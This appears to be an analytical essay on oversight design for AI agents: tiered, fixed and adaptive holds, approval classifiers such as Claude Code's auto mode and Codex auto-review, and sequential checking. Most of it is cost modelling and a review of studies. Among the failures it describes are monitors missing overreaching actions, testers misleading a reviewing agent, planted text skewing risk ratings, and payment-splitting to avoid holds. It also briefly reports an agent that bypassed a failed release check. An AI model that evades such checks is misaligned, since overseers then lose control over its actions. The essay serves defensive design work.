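Suppose 90% of an agent's actions are routine, with an expected loss of $1 each, and 10% are risky, with an expected loss of $100 each. As before, errors take four hours on average to surface and waiting costs $2 an hour. The average expected loss is $10.90 per action, so the best fixed hold under the formula is about 1.2 hours.

| Policy | Cost per routine action | Cost per risky action | Average cost |
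|---|---|---|---|
| No hold | $1.00 | $100.00 | $10.90 |
| 1.2 hours for everything | $3.21 | $75.87 | $10.47 |
| None for routine, 10.1 hours for risky | $1.00 | $28.21 | $3.72 |

The fixed hold is barely better than no hold. It delays routine actions, which are not worth delaying, and catches only 27% of the errors in risky ones.

The tiers work this well only if the company sorts its actions correctly. In this example, though, the company would have to treat about 94% of its risky actions as routine, or about 39% of its routine actions as risky, before the tiers cost more than the fixed hold.

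Passing a risky action adds about $72 to its cost, while holding a routine one adds about $19. But routine actions are nine times as common, so excessive caution is the bigger problem for the policy here. Each percentage point of routine actions that the company wrongly holds adds 17 cents to the average cost of an action, compared with 7 cents for each percentage point of risky actions that it wrongly passes.

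If faulty risky actions do ten times as much damage, the order reverses:

| Expected loss per risky action | Fixed hold | Tiers with perfect sorting | Tiers lose if the company passes | Or if it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10.47 | $3.72 | 94% of risky actions | 39% of routine actions |
| $1,000 | $28.28 | $5.56 | 24% of risky actions | 67% of routine actions |

The two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, percentage point for percentage point, when the expected loss of a risky action is about $285.

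All these limits apply only if the company keeps the hold lengths it would choose if its sorting were perfect. If it knows that 39% of its routine actions end up in the risky tier, it should shorten that tier's hold from 10.1 to 4.2 hours, which would lower the average cost from $10.47 to about $8.

### Sorting in practice

People who study the question closely disagree about which risk class an action belongs in. Waghmare and Sufi built a registry that rates 536 agent tools from R0, for tools that only read, to R4, for those that disclose something to outsiders and for anything unrecognised. Sufi then rated 148 of the tools again, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the new ratings, 75 matched the registry and 67 were stricter, partly because of different assumptions about who might see a change and who could repair it. The sample included every tool in two of the smaller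 classes, so the rate of agreement across the whole registry could be higher or lower.

MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets toolmakers label their tools as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into risk ratings for 481 tools, and 118 differed from the registry's ratings. In 61 cases, the difference determined whether the agent would have to ask for approval. The labels were more lenient than the registry for 20 of these tools and stricter for 41. The registry is a draft made with AI help, so these differences don't prove that the labels are wrong.

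Finer sorting also didn't reduce interruptions. When Waghmare and Sufi applied their scheme to 1,209 harmless recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it produced 1,904 requests for approval. A simple rule that only separated reading from writing produced 1,895. The finer scheme stopped all 29 attack actions they could identify, compared with 18 for the simple rule, but it stopped the extra 11 only because it treated visits to web pages as a way to leak data.

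Meta sorts code changes on a much larger scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that accepts low-risk changes after automatic checks and leaves the rest for human reviewers. A model scores how likely each change is to cause an incident in Meta's live services. The system also considers where a change comes from. Meta's coding agent works from standard instructions for each type of task, and a set of instructions qualifies only after 60 days with no incidents and few reversals. Identical changes can therefore end up in different tiers if they come from different sets of instructions.

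RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes. They caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and developers reversed them a third as often. Much of this difference probably comes from selection. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. With that score, the flagged changes would be more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as the rest, even if people reviewed all changes the same way.

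The same accuracy would be useful for holds. Suppose the company could flag the 10% of its actions that account for 60% of the $10.90 average expected loss. It would do best to hold these for 8.4 hours and release the others immediately, at an average cost of $6.84. Compared with the fixed hold, this would save just over half as much as perfect sorting would.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces permission prompts with automatic approval, is an everyday example of tiered checks. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without a check. Edits inside the project folder also run unchecked, because the user can review and reverse them with version control. A separate model checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

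That model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it reviews the action again, reasoning step by step. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. The agent therefore can't use explanations to persuade the model to approve an action, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the model directly.

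Auto mode holds an action until the check finishes, rather than for a fixed time. This suits errors that are visible in the command itself, such as deleting branches the user never mentioned.

Anthropic measured what the second stage gains and loses, using its own employees' sessions and an earlier model, Sonnet 4.6, for the check:

| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
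| Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | 6.6% | 17% |

The sample had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate for both stages could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR", for example, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history.

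A false alarm usually causes little disruption, because the agent receives the reason for the refusal and tries another way. A person has to step in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session. Each false alarm would be much more disruptive for a company that held every flagged payment for ten hours.

Whether the second stage is worth having depends on the size of the loss. Suppose the company sorted its actions with the error rates in the table. With an expected loss of $100 per risky action, both stages together would give an average cost of $5.01, compared with $5.67 for the first stage alone. With an expected loss of $1,000, both stages would cost $21.91 and the first stage alone $14.73, because missed errors would now matter far more than false alarms. (The error rates come from coding, so they may not apply to payments.)

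### Published guidance and actual products

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends tiers of oversight in its guidance for companies that build agents. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* warns that uniform oversight either slows routine work or lets serious mistakes through. An action's impact and reversibility determine whether the agent acts alone, acts and notifies an operator, or waits for approval. In the middle tier, the operator monitors the agent's actions but does not hold them.

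AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* calls for no approval for reading, one reviewer for a low-risk change, and stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. If nobody responds in time, the system should normally block the action. Neither document considers how quickly an error would be detected. This matters less when a person reviews the action than when the action is simply held for a set time, because a reviewer who can recognise the error doesn't have to wait for its effects. A lawyer, for example, can find a bad clause months before it causes trouble.

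AWS wants fixed rules to make the final decision on an action's tier, because text planted by an attacker could cause a language model to rate a dangerous action as low-risk. Auto mode uses a model for the hard cases but hides tool results from it, which removes the most direct route for such an attack. Fixed rules also have a weakness, since they can reliably detect a payment above €5,000 but not whether the user meant to authorise it.

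In May 2026, products seemed to lag well behind this guidance. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, but the paper reports that none had adopted risk-adaptive screening, which approves low-risk actions automatically and asks a person about the others. Its appendix qualifies this, noting that OpenAI's Codex came close, because it asked only when an action crossed the boundary of its sandbox (a restricted area in which the agent can work freely), and that Cursor asked only about actions it classified as high-risk.

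The figure of zero is out of date. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewing agent that OpenAI added to Codex in April 2026. In a typical set of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in three.

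The reviewing agent stopped 90.3% of overreaching actions in a test with artificial cases, but OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the agent does not review actions that the sandbox already allows, so it would not stop a harmful change inside the sandbox.

Cursor has introduced a similar check and made it the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the check is more lenient when less is at stake. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

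At least three of the survey's 21 products, including Claude Code, now screen actions by risk. All three mostly replace the person with a model and hold an action only until the model decides. They show that graded checks are practical, but they provide no evidence about setting different hold times for different classes of action.

### The case for a fixed hold

A fixed hold is predictable. If every payment leaves one day after the agent creates it, the haulier can plan around the delay. With tiered holds, a supplier may receive one payment at once and the next a day later without knowing why.

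A uniform hold is also simple to audit. An auditor can compare two timestamps, whereas a tiered hold also requires a record of why the system put each action in its tier. Huang and Zhou point out that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones make the classifier a burden to maintain. This may be partly why most projects that adopted a Dependabot cooldown set one general delay.

Users and agents have more opportunity to game holds set by class of risk than a fixed hold. If payments above €5,000 wait a day and smaller ones leave at once, an agent can avoid the wait by splitting €7,400 into two payments of €3,700, even without malicious intent. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that failed a check before releasing software and tried again with an option that skipped the check. Users also widen the class of actions that face the loosest rules. Trębacz and colleagues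 found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that starts with "python", similar to the broad standing rules in Claude Code.

A company can make tiers harder to game by adding up payments to the same supplier over several days, and by assigning tiers with fixed rules rather than letting the agent choose. It could also put anything it doesn't recognise in the strictest tier, as Waghmare and Sufi do. But in the example above, that would cost more than the fixed hold if more than 39% of routine actions ended up in the strictest tier.

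A fixed hold's simplicity is most attractive when the actions are similar. If routine actions in the example had an expected loss of $50 instead of $1, the best fixed hold would cost $23.42 per action and the best tiers would cost $23.22. The 20-cent saving might not cover the cost of sorting actions into tiers.

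## Adjusting a hold as evidence arrives

With an adaptive hold, the system lengthens or shortens the wait for each action as evidence about that action arrives, rather than setting the length in advance. It might release a payment once a program has matched it to an invoice, or hold it longer after a warning. An adaptive hold can do better than tiers if useful evidence arrives during the wait, because tiers use only what the company knows when the agent produces the action.

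### When nothing happens

Silence alone gives an adaptive hold no advantage. Suppose the only possible evidence about a payment is an alarm, which cancels it. The longer the payment waits without an alarm, the less likely it is to be faulty. If errors surface at a steady rate, the probability of a fault after t quiet hours is

p·e^(−t/m) / (1 − p + p·e^(−t/m)).

In the payment example, where 1% of payments are faulty and errors take four hours on average to surface, the probability falls like this:

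| Quiet hours | Probability that the payment is faulty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.37% |
| 8 | 0.14% |
| 10.1 | 0.08% |
| 12 | 0.05% |

Holding a payment for another hour is worth the $2 it costs only while the probability is above c·m/L, which is 0.08%. The probability falls to that level after 10.1 hours, the same length that the formula gave for a timed hold. It falls at the same rate for every quiet payment, so the company can calculate the release time before the agent produces its first payment. A system that recalculated the probability every minute would release each quiet payment at the same time as a well-set timer.

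An adaptive hold helps only when it responds to evidence that differs between payments, such as a finished comparison, a reply from the supplier or a second request for the same invoice.

### Releasing when the check finishes

Suppose a program checks payments and finds every error. Its check times are exponentially distributed with an average of one hour, so some checks finish within minutes and a few take several hours. A fixed hold would have to last three hours to cover 95% of the checks. If the system instead releases each payment as soon as its check finishes, payments wait one hour on average and no error gets through.

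| Policy | Cost of waiting | Remaining loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-hour timer | $6.00 | $5.00 | $11.00 |
| Best timer (3.9 hours) | $7.82 | $2.00 | $9.82 |
| Release on completion | $2.00 | $0 | $2.00 |

All three policies use the same program. With a timer, silence can mean either that the program found nothing or that it is still running, so legitimate payments have to wait until it has probably finished. A message sent when the check finishes removes this uncertainty.

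The gain comes from the spread. If every check took exactly one hour, a one-hour timer would do just as well.

### Weighing several uncertain checks

Most checks are sometimes wrong, so the company may want to run more than one. It can use sequential testing, a method that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. After each check, the company updates the odds that the payment is faulty. It cancels the payment if the odds rise above an upper limit, releases it if they fall below a lower limit, and otherwise runs another check.

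Suppose 10% of payments to new suppliers are faulty, a faulty payment loses $1,000, and cancelling a sound one costs $150. Each check takes five hours, at a cost of $10, and is right 90% of the time. A warning is then nine times as likely for a faulty payment as for a sound one, so it multiplies the odds that the payment is faulty by nine, while an all-clear divides them by nine.

| Results so far | Odds of a fault | Probability | Best step |
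|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% | Check |
| One all-clear | 1 to 81 | 1.2% | Release |
| One warning | 1 to 1 | 50% | Check again |
| One warning, one all-clear | 1 to 9 | 10% | Check again |
| Two warnings | 9 to 1 | 90% | Cancel |

Each limit is the point at which checking further would raise the expected cost. After one all-clear, releasing the payment loses $12 on average, compared with $14 if the company keeps checking. After two warnings, cancelling costs $15 on average, and checking further would cost $17. If a check took only one hour and cost $2, the limits would be further apart, and the company should release a payment once all-clears outnumber warnings by two and cancel it once warnings outnumber all-clears by three.

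With the $10 checks, this policy runs 1.3 checks per payment and costs about $25 in total. The best fixed plan is a single check for every payment, which costs $33.50. (These numbers are invented.)

*Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem for a system that asks several language models a yes-or-no question, one model at a time. The question could be whether an agent's action is safe. The models differ in price, speed and accuracy, and waiting is penalized. The system stops once the probability of a wrong answer is below a set level.

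When that level is very low, two models are nearly enough, however many are available. One should be good at confirming "yes" and the other at confirming "no", and the system queries whichever one matches the answer that currently looks more likely. In one example, each model provides evidence five times as fast when the answer it is good at confirming is true. Relying on only one of them eventually costs three times as much as switching between them. A company could similarly use an invoice match to confirm that a payment is sound and a call to the supplier to confirm that it is wrong.

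Li and colleagues also prove that making a fixed number of queries can cost four times as much as stopping when the evidence is sufficient. A fixed plan must include enough queries to allow for unlucky runs of misleading answers, and it uses all of them every time. The ratio approaches four when evidence is very weak, error requirements are very strict and waiting is free. In the payment example, stopping early reduces the cost by only about a quarter.

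To test the two-model policy, Li and colleagues measured how well 18 language models judged solutions to university maths problems, then simulated the policy with those accuracies. At high confidence levels, the policy cost only a few per cent more than a benchmark that could use all 18 models. But the simulation treated every answer as independent, and real models' answers often aren't.

### Tests on agents

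*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* provides the most direct comparison of adaptive and fixed checking for agents. Its adaptive system reconsiders after each result whether another check is worthwhile. In ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents do tasks such as sending messages, the adaptive system spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed version with the same information. Neither version approved any harmful actions.

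The results were less clear in AppWorld, another simulated environment. The adaptive version spent 21.3% less on checks and approved slightly fewer harmful actions (7.9% against 8.4%), but it also completed fewer tasks (28.0% against 30.5%). The margins of error were wide. Both tests measured the cost of checks rather than hours of delay.

A simple stopping rule can end the checks too early, because sometimes two checks together can change a decision that neither could change alone. A version that considered only the next check often stopped checking too early and carried out just 17.0% of the safe actions. When it could look two checks ahead, it carried out all of them.

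In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that decides after each turn of a conversation or agent run whether to raise an alarm or keep watching. A setting, α, is the weight on accuracy, and 1 − α is the weight on delay. More weight on delay generally makes the monitor stop earlier, just as a hold is shorter when waiting does more harm. An operator can change the setting without retraining the monitor. At its most accurate, the monitor judged between 78% and 94% of runs correctly, depending on the benchmark.

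Evidence of failure tended to come late. Three language models read failed runs from five benchmarks and rated how relevant each turn was to the failure. Only 5% to 11% of turns were highly relevant, and on average the first of them came 59% to 84% of the way through the run. The models rated the turns with hindsight, and their ratings concern whole runs rather than single actions. But if an agent prepares a payment early in a run, the fact that nothing has gone wrong yet is weak evidence that the payment is right. It would be safer to hold the payment until later in the run, as Cordon does.

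Circumstances can also change while a system gathers evidence. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) studies agents that manage mobile phone networks, for example by putting a transmitter to sleep when few people are using it. Before releasing such a command, the system may request data about neighbouring transmitters, but only if the data should arrive before the command's deadline. It then checks that nothing relevant has changed. In an emulated network, immediately resending commands that failed this final check raised on-time delivery from 77.3% to 89.9%.

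### Repairs during a hold

A hold also gives an agent time to correct an action that a check has rejected, but the correction may make it worse. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, study loops in which one model checks a plan and another rewrites it. If a rewrite fixes a wrong plan with probability a and breaks a right one with probability b, it helps on average only while the probability that the plan is already right is below

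a / (a + b).

This limit ranged from 29% to 95% across three settings that Wu and colleagues measured, so no single confidence level is a safe stopping point in every setting.

In a stress test on school maths problems with a deliberately mismatched prompt, five rounds of repair reduced the share of right answers from 70.0% to 11.6%. A rule that stopped repairs when they no longer seemed worthwhile reached 72.2%, which wasn't clearly better than making no repairs. In a more favourable setting, five rounds raised the share from 74.0% to 87.5%.

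The share of plans that pass the check doesn't reliably indicate which of these is happening. Wu and colleagues show mathematically that the pass rate can keep rising while the share of correct plans falls, if the checker is weak or its error rates change. In the stress test, repairs turned a right answer into a wrong one at least once in 55% of 500 problems, and the checker accepted 24% of those damaging repairs.

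With one checker that could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the stopping rule failed, and only 22.3% of answers were right after repair, compared with 80.3% without it. A cruder rule kept 79.3% right by replacing an answer only if the new one won at least five more of the checker's eight votes than the original. A company that lets its agent rewrite held payments should therefore keep the original and check the new version against the invoice as if it were a new payment.

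### Scores that are wrong about rare errors

Suppose a risk score gives a payment a 0.1% chance of being faulty when the true figure is 1%. The formula would shorten the hold from 10.1 hours to under one hour, and the average cost would rise from $28 to $82. The company might not notice that the score is wrong for a long time, because even 300 such payments with no known errors barely rule out a true rate of 1%, and only if someone would have noticed the errors.

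Correcting scores against past outcomes helps, but perhaps not enough. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, this correction reduced the average gap between predicted and actual error rates from 32 to 8 percentage points. That is a large improvement, but the errors in the test were fairly common, so the result is little evidence of whether a score can distinguish a 0.1% error rate from a 1% one.

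*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls calibration the key open question for such scores. The paper would let a score trigger extra approval but never override a fixed rule. Similarly, each class of action should have a minimum hold that no score can shorten. For supplier payments, that minimum should last until the payment has been compared with the invoice, rather than for a set number of hours.

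### Checks that make the same mistakes

The odds in the sequential example apply when the checks make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that the second check copies the first one's result half the time. After two warnings, the probability of a fault would then be 63% instead of 90%, and the company would cancel far more sound payments than it expected.

Language models share many of their mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

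Choosing better models or different suppliers may not prevent shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models from different companies on one benchmark. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, while Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even a different kind of automated judge made many of the same errors as language models.

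Adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled the independent information in Hossain and colleagues' test. But a majority vote of all eleven was right less often than a majority vote of the three leading models (91.5% against 93.3%), so variety isn't enough. None of these studies tested checks on payments. The safest response is probably to use a different source of information. A second model that reads the same misleading email may repeat the first one's mistake, but checking the original purchase order would reveal it.

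### Learning the wrong lesson from a quiet record

An adaptive system may also adjust its holds based on past results. If it learns from approvals, those given out of habit will skew its holds. If a clerk approved 1,000 payments without reading them and ten were wrong, the log would show no errors, and the system would calculate that no hold is needed. It should learn only from payments that someone has compared with the invoice.

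A record with few errors can mislead even when nobody is careless, because a shorter hold catches fewer errors. Suppose 0.3% of payments are faulty, so that the expected loss is $30 per payment and the best hold is 5.3 hours. That hold catches 73% of the errors, and the others surface months later. If the company estimates its error rate only from the errors caught during the hold, it gets 0.22% and shortens the hold to four hours. The shorter hold catches only 64%, so the next estimate is even lower, and the tenth revision eliminates the hold. The company then catches no errors, so its record looks perfect, but the average cost has risen from about $19 to $30 per payment.

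The collapse isn't inevitable. With an error rate of 1%, the same procedure settles at 9.7 hours, only slightly below the best length. But the company can't tell from the errors it catches which case it is in.

It can find out by holding a small random share of payments for longer, whatever their score or record. Holding 2% of them for 24 hours instead of 5.3 would raise the average cost of delay by about 75 cents per payment. If someone keeps checking during the extra hours, any errors that surface then are ones the normal hold would have missed.

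### Delays that nobody can predict

Under release on completion, the haulier in the payment example might be paid after ten minutes or after four hours. This can be worse for the haulier than a steady delay, because an early payment doesn't make up for a late one that leaves a truck idle. Li and colleagues account for this by making the penalty for waiting grow faster than the wait itself. In their example with two models, relying on one model incurs three times the penalty of switching between them if the penalty grows linearly with the wait, and 13 times if it grows with the square of the wait.

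A hard maximum on the hold makes the delay easier to plan around. About 98% of the checks in the example finish within four hours, so the company could promise a decision by then and pass the other 2% to the bookkeeper. If nobody is available, the system should reject the payment, as Zhang's system does, because releasing it would give an attacker a reason to stall the check until time runs out.

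### Estimating F(t) from a company's own logs

To set any of these limits, a company needs to know how quickly its errors surface. When a hold ends with no known error, the company should log the payment as "no error known so far" rather than "correct", and update the entry if an error surfaces later. Its logs can then provide part of the answer.

The log then shows p·F(t), the share of all payments that people have found to be faulty by each age. Suppose this is 0.6% after one day. To get F, the company also needs p, which it can estimate by checking a random sample of old payments. If 1% of the sample is wrong, F at one day is 60%. But if that 1% comes from ten errors in 1,000 payments, the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, so F at one day could be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

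Planted errors give a more precise answer because the company knows how many there are. It could put altered copies of real payments in the queue and set the bank connection to block them, so a missed one does no harm. Some will reach the end of their hold unnoticed. The company shouldn't count these as errors nobody would ever find, because someone might have found them in a longer hold.

A survival curve handles this by counting, at each stage, only the errors that are still under observation. Medical researchers use the same method when patients leave a study early. Suppose the company plants 40 errors and randomly assigns 23 to a four-hour hold and 17 to a 24-hour hold:

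| Period | Errors under observation | Found | Share of these not found | Share not found since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 hours | 40 | 16 | 60% | 60% |
| 4 to 24 hours | 10 | 5 | 50% | 30% |

Of the 24 errors that nobody found in the first four hours, 14 left the queue when their hold ended, so ten remained. The estimate of F at 24 hours is 70%. Dividing the 21 errors found by the 40 planted would give 52%, which is too low.

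With so few errors, the true value could still be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. If the company followed 100 planted errors for the full 24 hours, it would know F to within about nine percentage points.

Random assignment matters because if the company gave longer holds to payments that looked suspicious, the errors still under observation after four hours would be easier to spot than those that had left, and the estimate would be too high. The planted errors should also copy the kinds of mistakes the company's audits find. Planting wrong amounts is of little use if the agent tends to choose the wrong supplier. The company should plant a new batch whenever it changes the agent's model or the check.
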